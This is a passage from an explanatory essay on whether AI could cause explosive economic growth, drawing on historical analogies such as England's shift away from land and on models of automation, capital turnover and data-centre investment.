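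But better software also reduces the computing power that many experiments need. If researchers can train a test model with half the computing power, they can run twice as many tests on the same machines. If that were true of every experiment, the threshold would return to 1. This is unlikely, because some ideas work on small models and fail on large ones, and the largest models keep getting larger. The threshold is probably between 1 and 1.8, and estimates of r are too rough to show whether r is above it.

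Tadepalli argues that computing power also explains much of what METR found. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more computers for experiments. Counting that extra computing power reduces AI's share of the acceleration to below 50%. For example, if labour and research compute grew at the same rate, labour would account for 55% of the acceleration under the formula. If AI supplied 80% of the added labour, AI's share would be 44%. METR's finding about training compute does not address this objection, because experiments also use computing power.

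The correction changes the forecast more than it weakens the case for a feedback loop. When a company buys more computers because AI has made them worth buying, that purchase is part of the hardware loop, which Davidson and colleagues also count. But the supply of chips and electricity limits how fast this loop can run. A company can also move computers from serving customers to research, but only until it has moved them all.

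Waiting time is a separate limit. A month-long training run takes a month no matter how many AI researchers are waiting for the result. They can run more tests at once and choose them better, but tests that depend on earlier results must still run in sequence. This would limit the speed of the loop, especially in its later stages, when software efficiency would double every few weeks according to the formula. It is a much weaker objection to the first few doublings, which would each take several months to a year.

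### Other sciences need laboratories

Most research outside software involves physical work. Biologists grow cells, and engineers build prototypes and wait to see whether they break. AI might therefore transform AI research but leave medicine or materials science largely unchanged.

How far AI could speed up such fields depends on the share of the research it can do and how fast AI labour grows. With an elasticity of 1 and a share of 5%, a thousandfold increase in AI labour raises research effort by only 41%. But if AI labour grew 20-fold a year, the same 5% share would raise research effort by about 16% a year, compared with average growth of 4.3% a year in American research effort since the 1930s. So even modest automation outside software could matter, provided AI labour keeps growing at that rate and laboratory work does not become a complete bottleneck.

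The second condition is the doubtful one, because an elasticity of 1 implies that enough thinking could replace almost any amount of laboratory work. Better analysis can make some experiments unnecessary, for instance by ruling out drugs that would fail, but no amount of it can replace a five-year trial meant to show what happens after five years. For fields that depend on such trials, the 16% figure is too high, possibly by a wide margin.

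### Faster software progress need not raise GDP

METR measured benchmark scores on well-specified tasks, and Bot Mutiny notes METR's warning that the link between these scores and broader real-world ability is uncertain. The link from ability to GDP is even looser, because a technology can improve explosively by its own measure but have only a modest effect on output if the rest of production does not improve with it. For example, the number of transistors on a chip rose about two-million-fold between the early 1970s and 2014, while American output per person kept growing at about 2% a year.

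In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues expect a larger effect if abundant AI labour spreads through the economy, because it could speed up both research outside AI and the production of goods and services. AI could lower the cost of a much larger part of people's work than chips did, because chips made calculation cheap and calculation was a small part of most jobs.

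In the formula for the hardware loop, that difference appears as a higher value of e, which better software doesn't raise by itself. If e stayed at 0.1, a thousandfold increase in AI work would double output, and doubling it again would take another thousandfold increase.

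## Escaping a fixed input: land in England, labour today

AI work adds little to output as long as most production still needs people. Land once limited the English economy in a similar way, because its supply was fixed and almost all food, clothing, timber and fuel came from it. Between about 1760 and 1860, English production came to depend much less on land, and growth sped up. If AI made production depend less on human labour, growth might speed up again, and the English case offers some guidance on how fast that could happen.

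### Reading productivity from wages

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimated English productivity from 1250 to 1870 without relying on estimates of output. They mainly used the wages of unskilled building workers and the size of the population, which are among the best-measured series for the period. These two are linked by the labour demand curve, which gives the wage that employers will pay for each size of workforce. With a fixed amount of land Z, which has the exponent h in the production function, the curve is

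W = (1−h) A (Z/L)^h

growth of W = growth of A − h × growth of L

W is the real wage. When more people work the same land, each extra worker adds less, so the wage falls along the curve. Better techniques shift the whole curve up, raising the wage at every population size. If we know h, we can subtract the effect of population from the wage and attribute the rest to productivity.

It is hard to estimate h because wages also affect population. The Black Death of 1348 helps because it killed people for reasons unrelated to wages or techniques. Bouscasse and his colleagues compared the 1340s with the 1360s and attributed the change in wages to the fall in population. They skipped the 1350s because a law of 1351 was meant to hold wages at their old level. The comparison gave a slope of 0.70, so losing a third of the workforce raises the survivors' wages by about a third.

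A plot of wages against population shows the main result even without a model. From 1300 to 1450, plagues halved the population and wages rose. The population then recovered and wages fell, until by 1630 both were almost exactly back at their 1300 levels. If productivity had grown in between, the same number of people would have earned more. After 1630, wages rose above the old curve.

Bouscasse and colleagues estimated productivity growth with three versions of their model. The rates are percentages per decade.

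| Version | Before 1600 | 1600 to 1800 | 1810 to 1860 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0 | 4 | 19 |
| With capital | 0 | 3 | 16 |
| With capital, and land's role free to change after 1760 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

They prefer the last version. In all three, productivity starts to grow around 1600, although the simplest one gives only a 59% chance that this growth began before 1640.

The fall from 16% to 5% comes from evidence on land rents. Population and capital both grew quickly after 1760. If production had still needed land as much as before, land would have become very scarce and rents would have soared. Rents rose only modestly, so land must have become less important. In the preferred version its exponent falls from 0.54 to 0.29 by 1860. (An exponent of 0.54 is consistent with the slope of 0.70, because capital also adjusts to the size of the workforce.)

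As land became less important, population growth lowered wages less. England's population grew by about 10% a decade between 1740 and 1860. At the old slope, that growth would have lowered wages by about 7% a decade, but at the 1860 slope it would have lowered them by less than 5%. Labour's exponent also rose from 0.23 to 0.36, so workers received a larger share of output. Wages could therefore rise with much less productivity growth.

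This result depends on the assumption that employers paid workers the value of what they added. A constant gap between wages and that value would not affect the estimates, but a gap that shrank as labour markets became freer would look like productivity growth. Estimates from other evidence vary. The economic historian Robert Allen, who compared output with inputs in farming alone, found that productivity was 162% higher in 1850 than in 1500, while Clark's series for the whole economy shows essentially no change. Bouscasse and colleagues put the rise at 95%.

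Bouscasse and his colleagues acknowledge that whether to call the move away from land a form of productivity growth is partly a matter of definition. The two combine to raise long-run incomes. In a version of the model that allows working days to vary, productivity growth of 6% a decade eventually raises wages fourfold with land's exponent at its preindustrial value, and 18-fold with the exponent at its 1860 value. Both figures assume that population keeps responding to wages as Malthus described.

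### Energy without fields

In *The Path to Sustained Growth*, the economic historian E. A. Wrigley attributes England's escape from the limits of its land to a new source of energy. Before coal, people got nearly all their energy from each year's plant growth, so getting more energy required more land. They burned wood for heat, and food and fodder powered workers and animals. Adam Smith and David Ricardo concluded from this kind of limit that growth could not continue indefinitely.

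Coal removed the limit because it formed from plants that grew millions of years ago. An article on VoxEU, a site where economists summarise their research, gives Wrigley's estimates of energy use in England and Wales. One petajoule is about the energy in 35,000 tonnes of coal.

| Period | Coal (petajoules a year) | All other sources | Coal's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1561–70 | 7 | 58 | 11% |
| 1700–09 | 84 | 85 | 50% |
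| 1800–09 | 409 | 108 | 79% |
| 1850–59 | 1,689 | 146 | 92% |

England's population grew more than fivefold over these three centuries, while energy from sources other than coal grew only two-and-a-half-fold. Without coal, each person would have had less than half as much energy as at the start. To smelt as much iron with charcoal as it produced in the mid-nineteenth century, Britain would have needed woodland covering its entire surface.

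But the table also shows that coal provided half of all energy a century before the Industrial Revolution was well under way. According to *England’s early energy transition to fossil fuels*, coal overtook firewood in the early seventeenth century and its use grew by about 1.7% a year between 1560 and 1800, mostly for heat. Muscles still did nearly all the mechanical work. Only the steam engine could turn heat into motion on a large scale, and it took most of the eighteenth century to become efficient and versatile.

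The early spread of coal complicates the estimates from wages. Bouscasse and his colleagues held land's exponent constant before about 1760, because data on the capital stock begin then. If coal was already making land less important, some of the productivity growth they found between 1600 and 1800 may have reflected this declining dependence on land. Their model also does not include coal explicitly. Their finding that land mattered less after 1760 fits Wrigley's explanation, but a shrinking share of food in total production would have had a similar effect.

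### A new technology becomes worth using

Bouscasse and colleagues measured the fall in land's importance but did not model why it happened. Hansen and Prescott (1998), in *Malthus to Solow*, derive the fall from firms' choices between two technologies that make the same good. One, like a family farm, uses land, labour and a little capital, while the other, like a factory, uses only labour and capital. Both improve over time, whether or not anyone is using them.

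At first the factory technology is too poor to cover the cost of workers and machines at the going wage and rate of return. Only farms operate, and population growth absorbs every improvement, as in Malthus's theory. Eventually the factory technology becomes good enough to make a profit, and workers and capital begin to move from farms to factories. The switch requires no other change at that moment, and it is inevitable as long as the factory technology keeps improving.

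Hansen and Prescott set land's share at 30% and simulated the economy in steps of 35 years. The move off farms took three steps, or about a century, and left less than 1% of labour and capital there. The simulated value of land also fell relative to output. The value of US farmland fell from 88% of GDP in 1870 to 37% in 1929 and 9% in 1990.

The model explains the timing of the switch better than the growth that follows it. Hansen and Prescott assumed that productivity rises by 3.2% every 35 years on farms and by 52% in factories, or about 0.09% and 1.2% a year. They chose the higher figure to match growth after the Second World War. With capital's share in factories at 0.4, productivity growth of 1.2% a year raises output per person by 2% a year in the long run. If factory productivity had grown as slowly as farm productivity, output per person would have grown by only 0.15% a year after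 the switch. Escaping from land allowed better technology to raise incomes permanently, but fast growth also required technology to improve faster.

Bouscasse and his colleagues give land a large role but still find that productivity growth more than doubled after 1810. This is a reason to doubt a claim in *Explosive growth from substitution*, a forum post that applies the English case to AI. The post argues that the move away from land would have been enough to produce the observed acceleration, even without other productivity growth.

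### Output when machines do all the work

The forum post compares land in preindustrial England with labour today. Labour has a larger role now than land had then. In the production function Y = A K^a L^(1−a), where K is capital and L is labour, labour's exponent is about 0.65 for the American economy. If AI and robots took over more and more of people's work, capital's exponent a would rise towards 1.

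Investment adds to capital and wear subtracts from it. If the economy invests a share s of its output and loses a share d of its capital each year, then

growth of K = s(Y/K) − d

Today diminishing returns lower Y/K as capital accumulates, so its growth slows. But when a reaches 1, labour drops out and the production function becomes Y = A K. Doubling the machines now doubles output, so Y/K stays the same however many machines there are. Output grows at the same rate as capital:

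growth of Y = s(Y/K) − d

Suppose that capital is worth three years of output, so that Y/K is 1/3, and that the saving rate s is 25% and the depreciation rate d is 5%. Growth is then 25% × 1/3 − 5%, or 3.3% a year. Full automation would let the economy keep growing at that rate forever without more workers or better technology, which no economy can do now, but American capital already grows about that fast.

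For growth of 30% a year at the same saving rate, Y/K has to be (30% + 5%) / 25%, or 1.4. The economy would have to produce output worth as much as its capital stock in under nine months instead of three years.

| Y/K | Growth with 25% saved | Growth with 50% saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| 2/3 | 11.7% | 28.3% |
| 1 | 20% | 45% |
| 1.4 | 30% | 65% |

Even with full automation, therefore, growth becomes explosive only if machines also become cheap relative to what they produce. Raising a does not determine how cheap they become. That depends on what it costs to build a machine that can do a person's work and how quickly factories can make them.

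Trammell and Korinek make a similar argument in the 2025 revision of their review. In their simplest case, machines are perfect substitutes for people, and A is the number of machines one machine can build in a year. They conclude that growth would be rapid unless people save almost nothing or A is very low. At today's ratio of output to capital, A would be about 1/3, which is already low by this standard.

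If technology keeps improving, Y/K rises and growth accelerates. At the recent American rate of TFP growth, 0.9% a year, Y/K would take about 160 years to rise from 1/3 to 1.4. At 10% a year, it would take 15 years. Automated research might bring such rates, so the two kinds of automation are much more powerful together than either is alone.

### How cheap an artificial worker has to be

Firms would start using artificial workers long before those workers were cheap enough for explosive growth. In another of Trammell and Korinek's models, a firm can spend its money either on ordinary equipment or on robots that do everything a worker does. As an economy accumulates equipment, wages rise and the return on more equipment stops improving. Robots become worth building when

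K/L > cost of a robot × a/(1−a)

This condition resembles the one for Hansen and Prescott's factories. Even if robots never get cheaper, rising wages eventually make them profitable. In the early 2020s, the United States had about $70 trillion of capital and 165 million workers, or about $424,000 of capital per worker. If a is 0.3, a robot that lasted as long as other equipment and cost nothing to run would be worth building for any price below about $1 million.

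Erdil and Besiroglu calculated in 2023 how cheap artificial workers would have to be for explosive growth. In their model, investors divide their money between AI workers and other capital, and technology does not improve at all. Growth exceeds 30% a year if

cost of an AI worker < $150,000 × s^(10/7)

With a saving rate of 25%, growth becomes explosive only if the cost is below about $21,000. At costs between roughly $21,000 and $1 million, firms would replace people with machines, but the economy would not grow explosively.

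Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that an AI worker would cost about $15,000 at the hardware prices of the time. They assumed that AI software would be as efficient as the human brain, which by one estimate performs 10^15 operations a second. If the brain performs 10^16, the cost rises to $150,000, and they accepted that explosive growth then looked unlikely at those prices. But the price of computing was halving about every two and a half years, and AI software might become more efficient than the brain.

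Their estimate also leaves out the cost of robot bodies. State-of-the-art industrial robots cost on the order of $100,000 each when Erdil and Besiroglu wrote. If each AI worker needed one, the total cost per worker would be about $115,000. In their model, that would give growth of about 9% a year before depreciation, or 4% if 5% of capital wore out each year. Many jobs need no robot, and mass production would probably make robots cheaper. But the calculation shows that the case for explosive growth depends heavily on the price of machines for physical work, even if thinking becomes almost free.

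Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument does not require such cheap workers. It applies the loop between output and research from the last section to the whole economy. If returns to research are 0.32, as estimated from the figures of Bloom and colleagues, growth speeds up when the exponents of all the inputs that people can accumulate add up to more than 0.68. Capital's exponent alone is far below that today. The exponents of capital and AI workers together would be above it, even if land and other natural resources kept a share of 5% or 10%. Growth would then speed up, though not necessarily soon.

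### The next fixed factor

Labour still limited growth after England escaped its dependence on land, and an economy that escaped its dependence on labour would likewise still need land, energy and minerals. Trammell and Korinek put the share of natural resources in output at under 5% and find no clear sign that it is rising, whereas land's exponent in the production function for preindustrial England was 0.54. They calculate that with a resource share of 5%, full automation would raise the long-run growth rate more than tenfold.

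Dividing TFP growth of 0.9% by 0.05 gives long-run growth of 18% a year, but the economy would take more than a century to reach that rate. With the same saving and depreciation rates as before, and Y/K starting at 1/3, growth would begin at about 4% a year, reach 7% after 50 years and 10% after a century. Capital has to accumulate before its larger exponent makes much difference, and TFP growth of 0.9% raises Y/K only slowly. Growth would rise sooner with faster technological progress or a sharp fall in the price of machines.

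Natural resources would probably not stop an acceleration early on. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that people have built on only about 1.5% of the world's habitable land, and that energy use could rise about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching the Earth. They conclude that output could grow at least a hundredfold even without using resources more efficiently. At 30% growth a year, that would take less than 18 years. Growth would then slow unless people found ways to produce more with each unit of land and energy. Natural resources could also come to limit growth even if their share of income is low today, because a fixed input's share rises as it becomes scarce if other inputs are poor substitutes for it.

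### How far the comparison holds

Land lost its importance slowly. Its exponent fell by about half in the century after 1760, and coal had already been spreading for two centuries by then. If labour's exponent fell by the same proportion over the next hundred years, from 0.65 to about 0.35, the long-run formula with TFP growth of 0.9% would give growth in output per worker of 2.6% a year instead of 1.4%. That would count as a new growth regime by the standard used for the Industrial Revolution, but it would be far from explosive. The 2.6% figure is probably too low, because automation would also add some productivity growth.

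The change may be faster this time because a company can copy a new AI model to thousands of computers within days, whereas miners had to dig coal and engineers spent decades improving the steam engine. Unlike coal, AI can also help with the research needed to automate more work. But these advantages apply mainly to software, since robots and power stations have to be built, just as steam engines did.

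The order in which AI replaces different kinds of work could matter as much as the speed. AI has progressed most in cognitive labour, and Erdil and Besiroglu count the difficulty of automating physical tasks among the more compelling reasons to doubt explosive growth. Coal went through a comparable stage when it could provide heat but not motion, so England still needed horses. It supplied half of England's energy by 1700, yet output per person grew by only about 0.3% a year over the following century. AI that automated only cognitive work would similarly leave the economy dependent on people for physical work.

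The analogy is imperfect because cognitive labour can help to design robots, whereas heat could not design a steam engine. The gap between automating cognitive work and automating physical work could therefore be much shorter than the one between coal fires and steam power. Until physical work is automated too, the tasks left to people keep a below 1, and how much they hold back output depends on how well machines can make up for them.

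Land and labour also differ in their uses. Coal could replace much of what land supplied because many industries shared a single need, energy. According to the forum post, people do far more varied work, and demand for some of it, such as health care, grows especially fast as incomes rise. Customers may also want a person for reasons unrelated to skill. For labour's share to fall about as much as land's did, it would have to fall in many industries at once, or in those that come to dominate the economy.

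The industries that make machines matter more than the rest, because if machines could build more machines without human help, the capital stock could grow quickly even while people remained necessary for making consumer goods. Trammell and Korinek consider a case in which consumer goods still need labour and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1. If capital grew by 30% a year and its exponent in consumer goods were 0.35, consumption would grow by about 10% a year and labour's share of output would not fall.

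The forum post therefore proposes measuring labour's share across AI's whole supply chain, from chip design and manufacturing to data-centre construction and electricity. A low and falling share would show that AI was becoming able to expand without more workers. Fast AI revenue growth does not show this, because a sector can grow quickly by hiring people or by buying from firms that do. In England, the equivalent evidence was that land rents stayed low while everything that used land was growing.

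So far the evidence does not point to an escape from labour. The post acknowledges that labour's share has not fallen much in the 2020s. Trammell and Korinek report that an earlier set of tests, updated to 2025, still shows no acceleration in growth and no surge in computing's share of capital. They also mention work in progress on the supply chains for robots and computer equipment, which has found little sign that machines are beginning to drive their own production. These results describe the economy before AI can do most work, so they are weak evidence about what would happen afterwards. If research is automated first, the change could also come with little warning in the economic data.

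## How fast capital can be built and replaced

Even if AI could do all of people's work, companies would still have to build the computers, robots and power stations the work required. Much new technology takes effect only through new equipment. A better furnace design, for example, doesn't improve the furnaces a steelmaker already owns. Economists call this embodied technical change, and Robert Solow put it into a growth model in 1960. In his model, every machine keeps the productivity of its vintage, the year it was built. An economy's productivity therefore depends on the age of its machines and on the best design available.

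In a preliminary draft of *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) attribute most past TFP growth in key American sectors to rising productivity of capital. Some of that rise may come from using old machines better, but a faster chip or a better engine helps only the firms that buy it. AI software is a partial exception because a company can run a new model on chips it already has.

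### Turnover time

Suppose that a stock of capital loses a share d of itself each year while the total grows at rate g. After t years, e^(−dt) of today's capital is left, and the whole stock is e^(gt) times as large as today. Dividing the first by the second gives

share of old capital = e^(−(d+g)t)

Half of the stock is new when this share has fallen to one half:

t = ln 2 / (d + g)

The table gives the years until half the stock is new. The 25% depreciation rate for AI chips is an assumption that the next part examines.

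| Capital | d | Stock grows 2% a year | 10% a year | 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 2.5% | 15 | 5.5 | 2.1 |
| Machinery | 12% | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| AI chips | 25% | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

Replacing 90% of the stock takes 3.3 times as long as replacing half, or about 51 years for buildings at 2% growth. Faster investment shortens these times even though old machines last just as long, because new machines outnumber them sooner.

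Faster growth of the capital stock also gives productivity a one-time boost. If each year's machines are better than the last by a rate q, the average machine is (d+g)/(d+g+q) times as productive as the newest. With q at 5%, the average machine is 74% as productive as the newest when the stock grows 2% a year, and 81% when it grows 10%. Moving to the faster rate makes the average machine about 11% more productive, after which it improves at 5% a year as before. Slow turnover delays the gains from a new technology but doesn't reduce them in the long run.

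### How long AI chips last

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, assume that AI capital loses 25% of its value a year, which corresponds to a life of four years, and that all other capital loses 7% a year. Zeoli (2026) reports in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that large cloud companies spread the cost of a chip over six years in their accounts, while sceptics think three would be right.

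The chips themselves last longer than that. Google Cloud shut down its last P100 chips in September 2026, nine years after their launch, and Microsoft's Azure retired the V100 after eight. In both cases the chips still worked. Each year, operators of one research cluster replaced 0.36% of one type of chip and 0.82% of a newer type. These rates are based on only six replaced cards, but even a tenfold error would leave them well below 25%.

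Most of a chip's loss of value therefore comes from competition with better chips, and its useful life depends on which resource is scarce. An operator short of electricity gains by replacing old chips with newer ones that do more computation with the same power, while one short of chips has good reason to keep the old ones running.

Investors care how long hardware lasts because assuming a longer life lowers the costs a company reports each year. The investor Michael Burry estimates that the largest technology companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replies that better software keeps old hardware productive. In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, Rajgopal (2026) objects that an old chip can still work even if the accounting is wrong or the investment earns too little.

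The dispute over how long equipment lasts matters less for turnover while spending keeps growing this fast. By Wachter and Wachter's figures for five large companies, if capital lasts four years, 53% of what is in place at the end of 2026 will be less than a year old. If it lasts nine, half will be less than two years old. The figures include some warehouses and offices, which last longer than chips. The dispute will matter more once the boom ends. Maintaining a capital stock worth $1.4 trillion costs about $475 billion a year if the equipment lasts three years and $160 billion if it lasts nine.

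### Catch-up growth in East Asia

The fastest sustained accumulation of capital by whole economies took place in East Asia. Wachter and Wachter report that output per person rose tenfold in Japan between 1945 and 1970, 13-fold in South Korea and tenfold in Taiwan between 1960 and 1990, and tenfold in China between 1990 and 2020. Those multiples imply growth of 8% to 10% a year. Angus Maddison's estimates put the Japanese and Korean multiples closer to seven, and Japan's growth partly reflects recovery from the war. But a sevenfold rise in 30 years is still 6.7% a year, more than three times the rate in economies at the technological frontier.

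Since Alwyn Young published *The Tyranny of Numbers* in 1995, economists have disputed how much of this growth came from capital. Young did growth accounting for four economies from 1966 to about 1990, leaving out farming in South Korea and Taiwan.

| Economy | Output growth, % a year | TFP growth, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Singapore | 8.7 | 0.2 |
| South Korea | 10.3 | 1.7 |
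| Taiwan | 9.4 | 2.6 |

Most of the growth came from larger inputs. Capital grew by roughly 8% to 13% a year, which doubles it every six to nine years. A rising share of the population worked, and workers had more schooling than before. Young concluded that productivity growth in these economies was no better than in many others.

The economist Chang-Tai Hsieh challenged Young's result for Singapore in 2002. If Singapore had accumulated capital that fast with hardly any improvement in technology, diminishing returns should have lowered the return on capital, but it stayed about constant. Hsieh estimated TFP growth from wages and returns to capital instead of from quantities. His estimate was more than two percentage points higher than Young's for Singapore and one point higher for Taiwan, but about the same for South Korea and Hong Kong.

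Richard Nelson and Howard Pack objected in 1999 to separating the two causes, arguing that firms could keep investing profitably only because they were learning to use technologies that were new to them. Embodied technical change strengthens this objection, because a Korean firm that bought a modern foreign machine acquired capital and technology together, and growth accounting may credit much of the gain to capital. Barry Bosworth and Susan Collins found a more even split for China, attributing about half of its 7.3% annual growth in output per worker between 1978 and 2004 to TFP and most of the rest to physical capital.

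These disputes are more about the causes of growth than its speed. By either side's figures, an economy run by people can double its capital twice in a row, each time in under a decade.

Frontier economies can't simply copy that record. By the formula in the last section, capital grows at s(Y/K) − d, and Y/K is high in a poor country because it has little capital relative to its output. If Y/K is 1/2, the saving rate s is 35% and depreciation d is 5%, capital grows by 12.5% a year. Once accumulation has lowered Y/K to 1/3, the same saving rate gives only 6.7%. East Asian firms could also buy tested machines from richer countries and draw new factory workers from farms and households. A frontier economy has to develop its next machines itself and has no comparable reserve of workers.

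AI workers would remove the shortage of labour and keep output per unit of capital (Y/K) from falling as it did in East Asia, so growth could be faster than it was there. But East Asian countries could import the machines they lacked, which the world as a whole could not do. The East Asian record is the best evidence of how fast people have built up factories and power stations across whole countries, but it is not an upper limit on AI-driven growth.

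### Data centres in 2026

Spending on AI equipment is growing much faster than capital did in East Asia, though from a small base. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together invested $150 billion in 2023, $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025. In mid-2026, Wachter and Wachter gave a forecast of $755 billion for that year, equal to about 14% of American private fixed investment, though the companies also build abroad. By October, according to Fortune, the four companies other than Oracle planned to spend up to about $740 billion. Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for all five in 2027, although none of them had issued a forecast for that year.

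One industry can grow this fast because it takes money, builders and electricity from others, but several of its suppliers cannot keep up. The International Energy Agency's November 2026 *World Energy Outlook*, as reported by Asianet Newsable, lists delays in connecting data centres to the grid and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging, the manufacturing step that joins a processor to its memory in a single unit. The agency expects data centres to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from about 485 in 2025, an increase of nearly 16% a year.

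Chips, electricity and the other inputs to computing are poor substitutes for one another, so the scarcest one limits how many servers can run. Extra spending eases the shortage only slowly, because new chip plants and power lines take years to build. In the meantime, some of that spending raises prices instead of adding machines, so dollar figures overstate how fast computing power is growing.

### What the spending implies about productivity

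Wachter and Wachter ask how large a rise in productivity would make this spending worthwhile. In their model, the amount of AI capital companies can profitably use rises in proportion to the AI sector's productivity.

They estimate the stock before the boom from the $155 billion that the five firms spent in 2022. If that only replaced the quarter of the stock that wore out, the stock was worth $620 billion. Between 2024 and 2027, the firms replace a quarter of the old stock, expand it to x times its size, and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of three further years:

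spending / old stock = 0.25 + (x − 1) + 3 × 0.25x

Spending over the four years comes to $2,452 billion, or 3.95 times the old stock, so x is about 2.7. The result does not depend very heavily on how long chips last, since x is about 3.0 if they last three years and 2.0 if they last nine.

The effect on GDP is much smaller, because the AI sector makes up only 3.1% of output in the model before the boom. Multiplying that by 2.7 adds about 5% to GDP. Wachter and Wachter then assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of 2029 and 2030.

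| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | GDP gain from AI by 2030 | Gain per year over seven years | Power capacity of AI capital (gigawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | 0.8% | 141 |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | 2.6% | 380 |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58% | 6.8% | 1,020 |

Only the moderate scenario rests on investment data. The size of the later jumps and the 50% chances are assumptions that Wachter and Wachter chose to represent maximum uncertainty. The other two scenarios therefore show what would happen if such jumps occurred, and are not evidence that investors expect them.

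Judging by the power column, the upper scenarios would be hard to build by 2030. The energy agency expects all the world's data centres to use 1,000 terawatt-hours a year, an average of 114 gigawatts. At full use, the singularity scenario's 1,020 gigawatts would be about nine times as much, or roughly twice the average electricity consumption of the United States. This assumes that a gigawatt of capacity costs $12.5 billion. Wachter and Wachter cite another estimate, $40 billion, which would reduce the 1,020 gigawatts to about 320, still far more than the agency expects.

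The moderate figure could be wrong too. Investment reflects what managers believe about productivity, and they can be wrong, as when telecoms companies laid too much optical fibre in the late 1990s. Firms may also be building for market shares that they can't all win. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge both possibilities, and add that cautious managers might instead invest too little.

Their long-run forecast is weaker. They infer from the low dividend yield on American shares that investors expect dividends to grow about 7% a year after inflation, and they use this as the growth rate of the AI sector. But the yield covers all large companies, not just those in AI, and many of them return cash by buying back shares, which lowers the yield and exaggerates the growth it implies.

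### Epoch AI's GATE model

*GATE* (2025), from the research institute Epoch AI, assumes AI's benefits and calculates how much investment they would justify, rather than inferring the benefits from investment. In its simulation, money buys computing power and research, computing power automates tasks, and automation raises output, some of which pays for more computing power. A hypothetical planner chooses the investment that maximizes the value of people's consumption over time.

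GATE represents the difficulty of building quickly as an extra cost. For capital other than computers, the formula is

total cost = I + a I² / (2K)

I is the new capital added in a year, K is the existing stock and a is a number of years. If a is 2, adding capital equal to 10% of the stock in a year costs 10% more than the normal price. Adding 50% costs 50% more, and doubling the stock costs twice the normal price.

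With the model's default settings, world output grows by 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, call that result extremely unlikely, and Epoch AI says the model's outputs are not its forecasts. Potlogea and Ho give more weight to the general finding that growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. They also ran a version in which developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors are unsure how far automation will go, and displaced workers never find other tasks. Growth still reached 12% a year once AI could do 40% of tasks.

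The default simulation also has the world investing $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about as much as the world actually invests in everything. The five companies in Wachter and Wachter's table invested $381 billion that year, less than a sixtieth as much. Potlogea and Ho could not fully explain the gap and treat it as some evidence that the world is investing too little in AI.

The gap is stronger evidence against the model. Nobody could have bought $25 trillion of AI equipment in 2025, because the chip plants and power stations to supply it did not exist. GATE's formula lets a planner overcome such shortages by paying more, and the model does not directly include limits on electricity supply or chip manufacturing. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, called some of its assumptions about adjustment costs controversial. He also criticised it for keeping the relationship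 between people and AI fixed, because better AI might go from assisting skilled workers to supervising them.

In its announcement of GATE, Epoch AI acknowledges another unrealistic assumption, that AI can replace all human labour without robots or other extra equipment. However, GATE also leaves out technological progress outside AI, which would make growth faster. The model is useful for comparing assumptions but of little use for estimating how fast the economy could build the machines that physical work requires.

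### Factories that build factories

If robots did all the work of making robots and factories, the speed of growth would depend on how long those factories took to reproduce themselves. Automated research might not raise growth dramatically without such factories, according to Trammell and Korinek. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) tried to estimate this doubling time, assuming cheap AI labour but today's physical technology.

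Davidson and Hadshar's first method compares the value that factories add each year with the value of their physical capital. American manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If all that added value went into new capital of the same kind, the stock would double in about two years. They think that better management by AI could shorten this by a factor of two to four, so they estimate a doubling time of a year or less.

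The second method starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. It works three times as many hours as an American labourer paid $40,000 a year and is twice as productive per hour, so its work is worth $240,000 a year and it pays for itself in five months. The robot's price assumes that the factories already exist, but doubling the number of robots would eventually require doubling the factories, which normally take one or two years to build. That lengthens the estimate to between one and two years. Cheaper design and management shorten it to about a year.

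The two methods give similar results partly because Davidson and Hadshar made large, rough corrections to both, and they describe the work as a rough note. The first method also leaves out the mines, power stations and railways that factories need, and these would have to double too.

Learning would speed up later doublings. Davidson and Hadshar find that in other industries, production usually has to double between one and five times before costs halve. Halving the cost of robots would double their growth rate. If costs halve every three doublings and the first doubling takes a year, the formula for hyperbolic growth applies with B = 1/3, and all later doublings together take less than four more years. In practice, the process would run into limits on energy and materials first. Slower learning in any part of the supply chain could also hold back the rest.

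*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) calculates the fastest rate at which a fully automated economy could reproduce itself, including its whole supply chain. The calculation uses official tables of what 402 American industries bought from one another in 2017, along with the equipment each one held. Physical output would double about once a year, or in well under two years if construction delays are included. Reinvesting only half of the output would lengthen the one-year estimate to 20 months, and replacing fossil fuels with solar power, batteries and nuclear plants at present costs would lengthen it to nearly two years.

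These rates apply to an economy that mostly makes machinery, materials and energy. At the economy-wide ratio of output to capital of 1/3, doubling the capital stock would take nearly three years, even with full automation and all output reinvested. Binder's economy grows faster partly because it contains fewer homes, shops and services. Its output also isn't equivalent to GDP, because the prices of manufactured goods would collapse as machines multiplied.

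A forum user who reposted Fin Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's analysis shows that an industrial explosion is possible but does very little to establish how likely it is. The tables show how much steel and electricity a factory needs, but not whether robots will be able to run one or whether governments will allow it. Binder argues that regulation would only move the build-out elsewhere, because any country that allowed the robots would become vastly richer.

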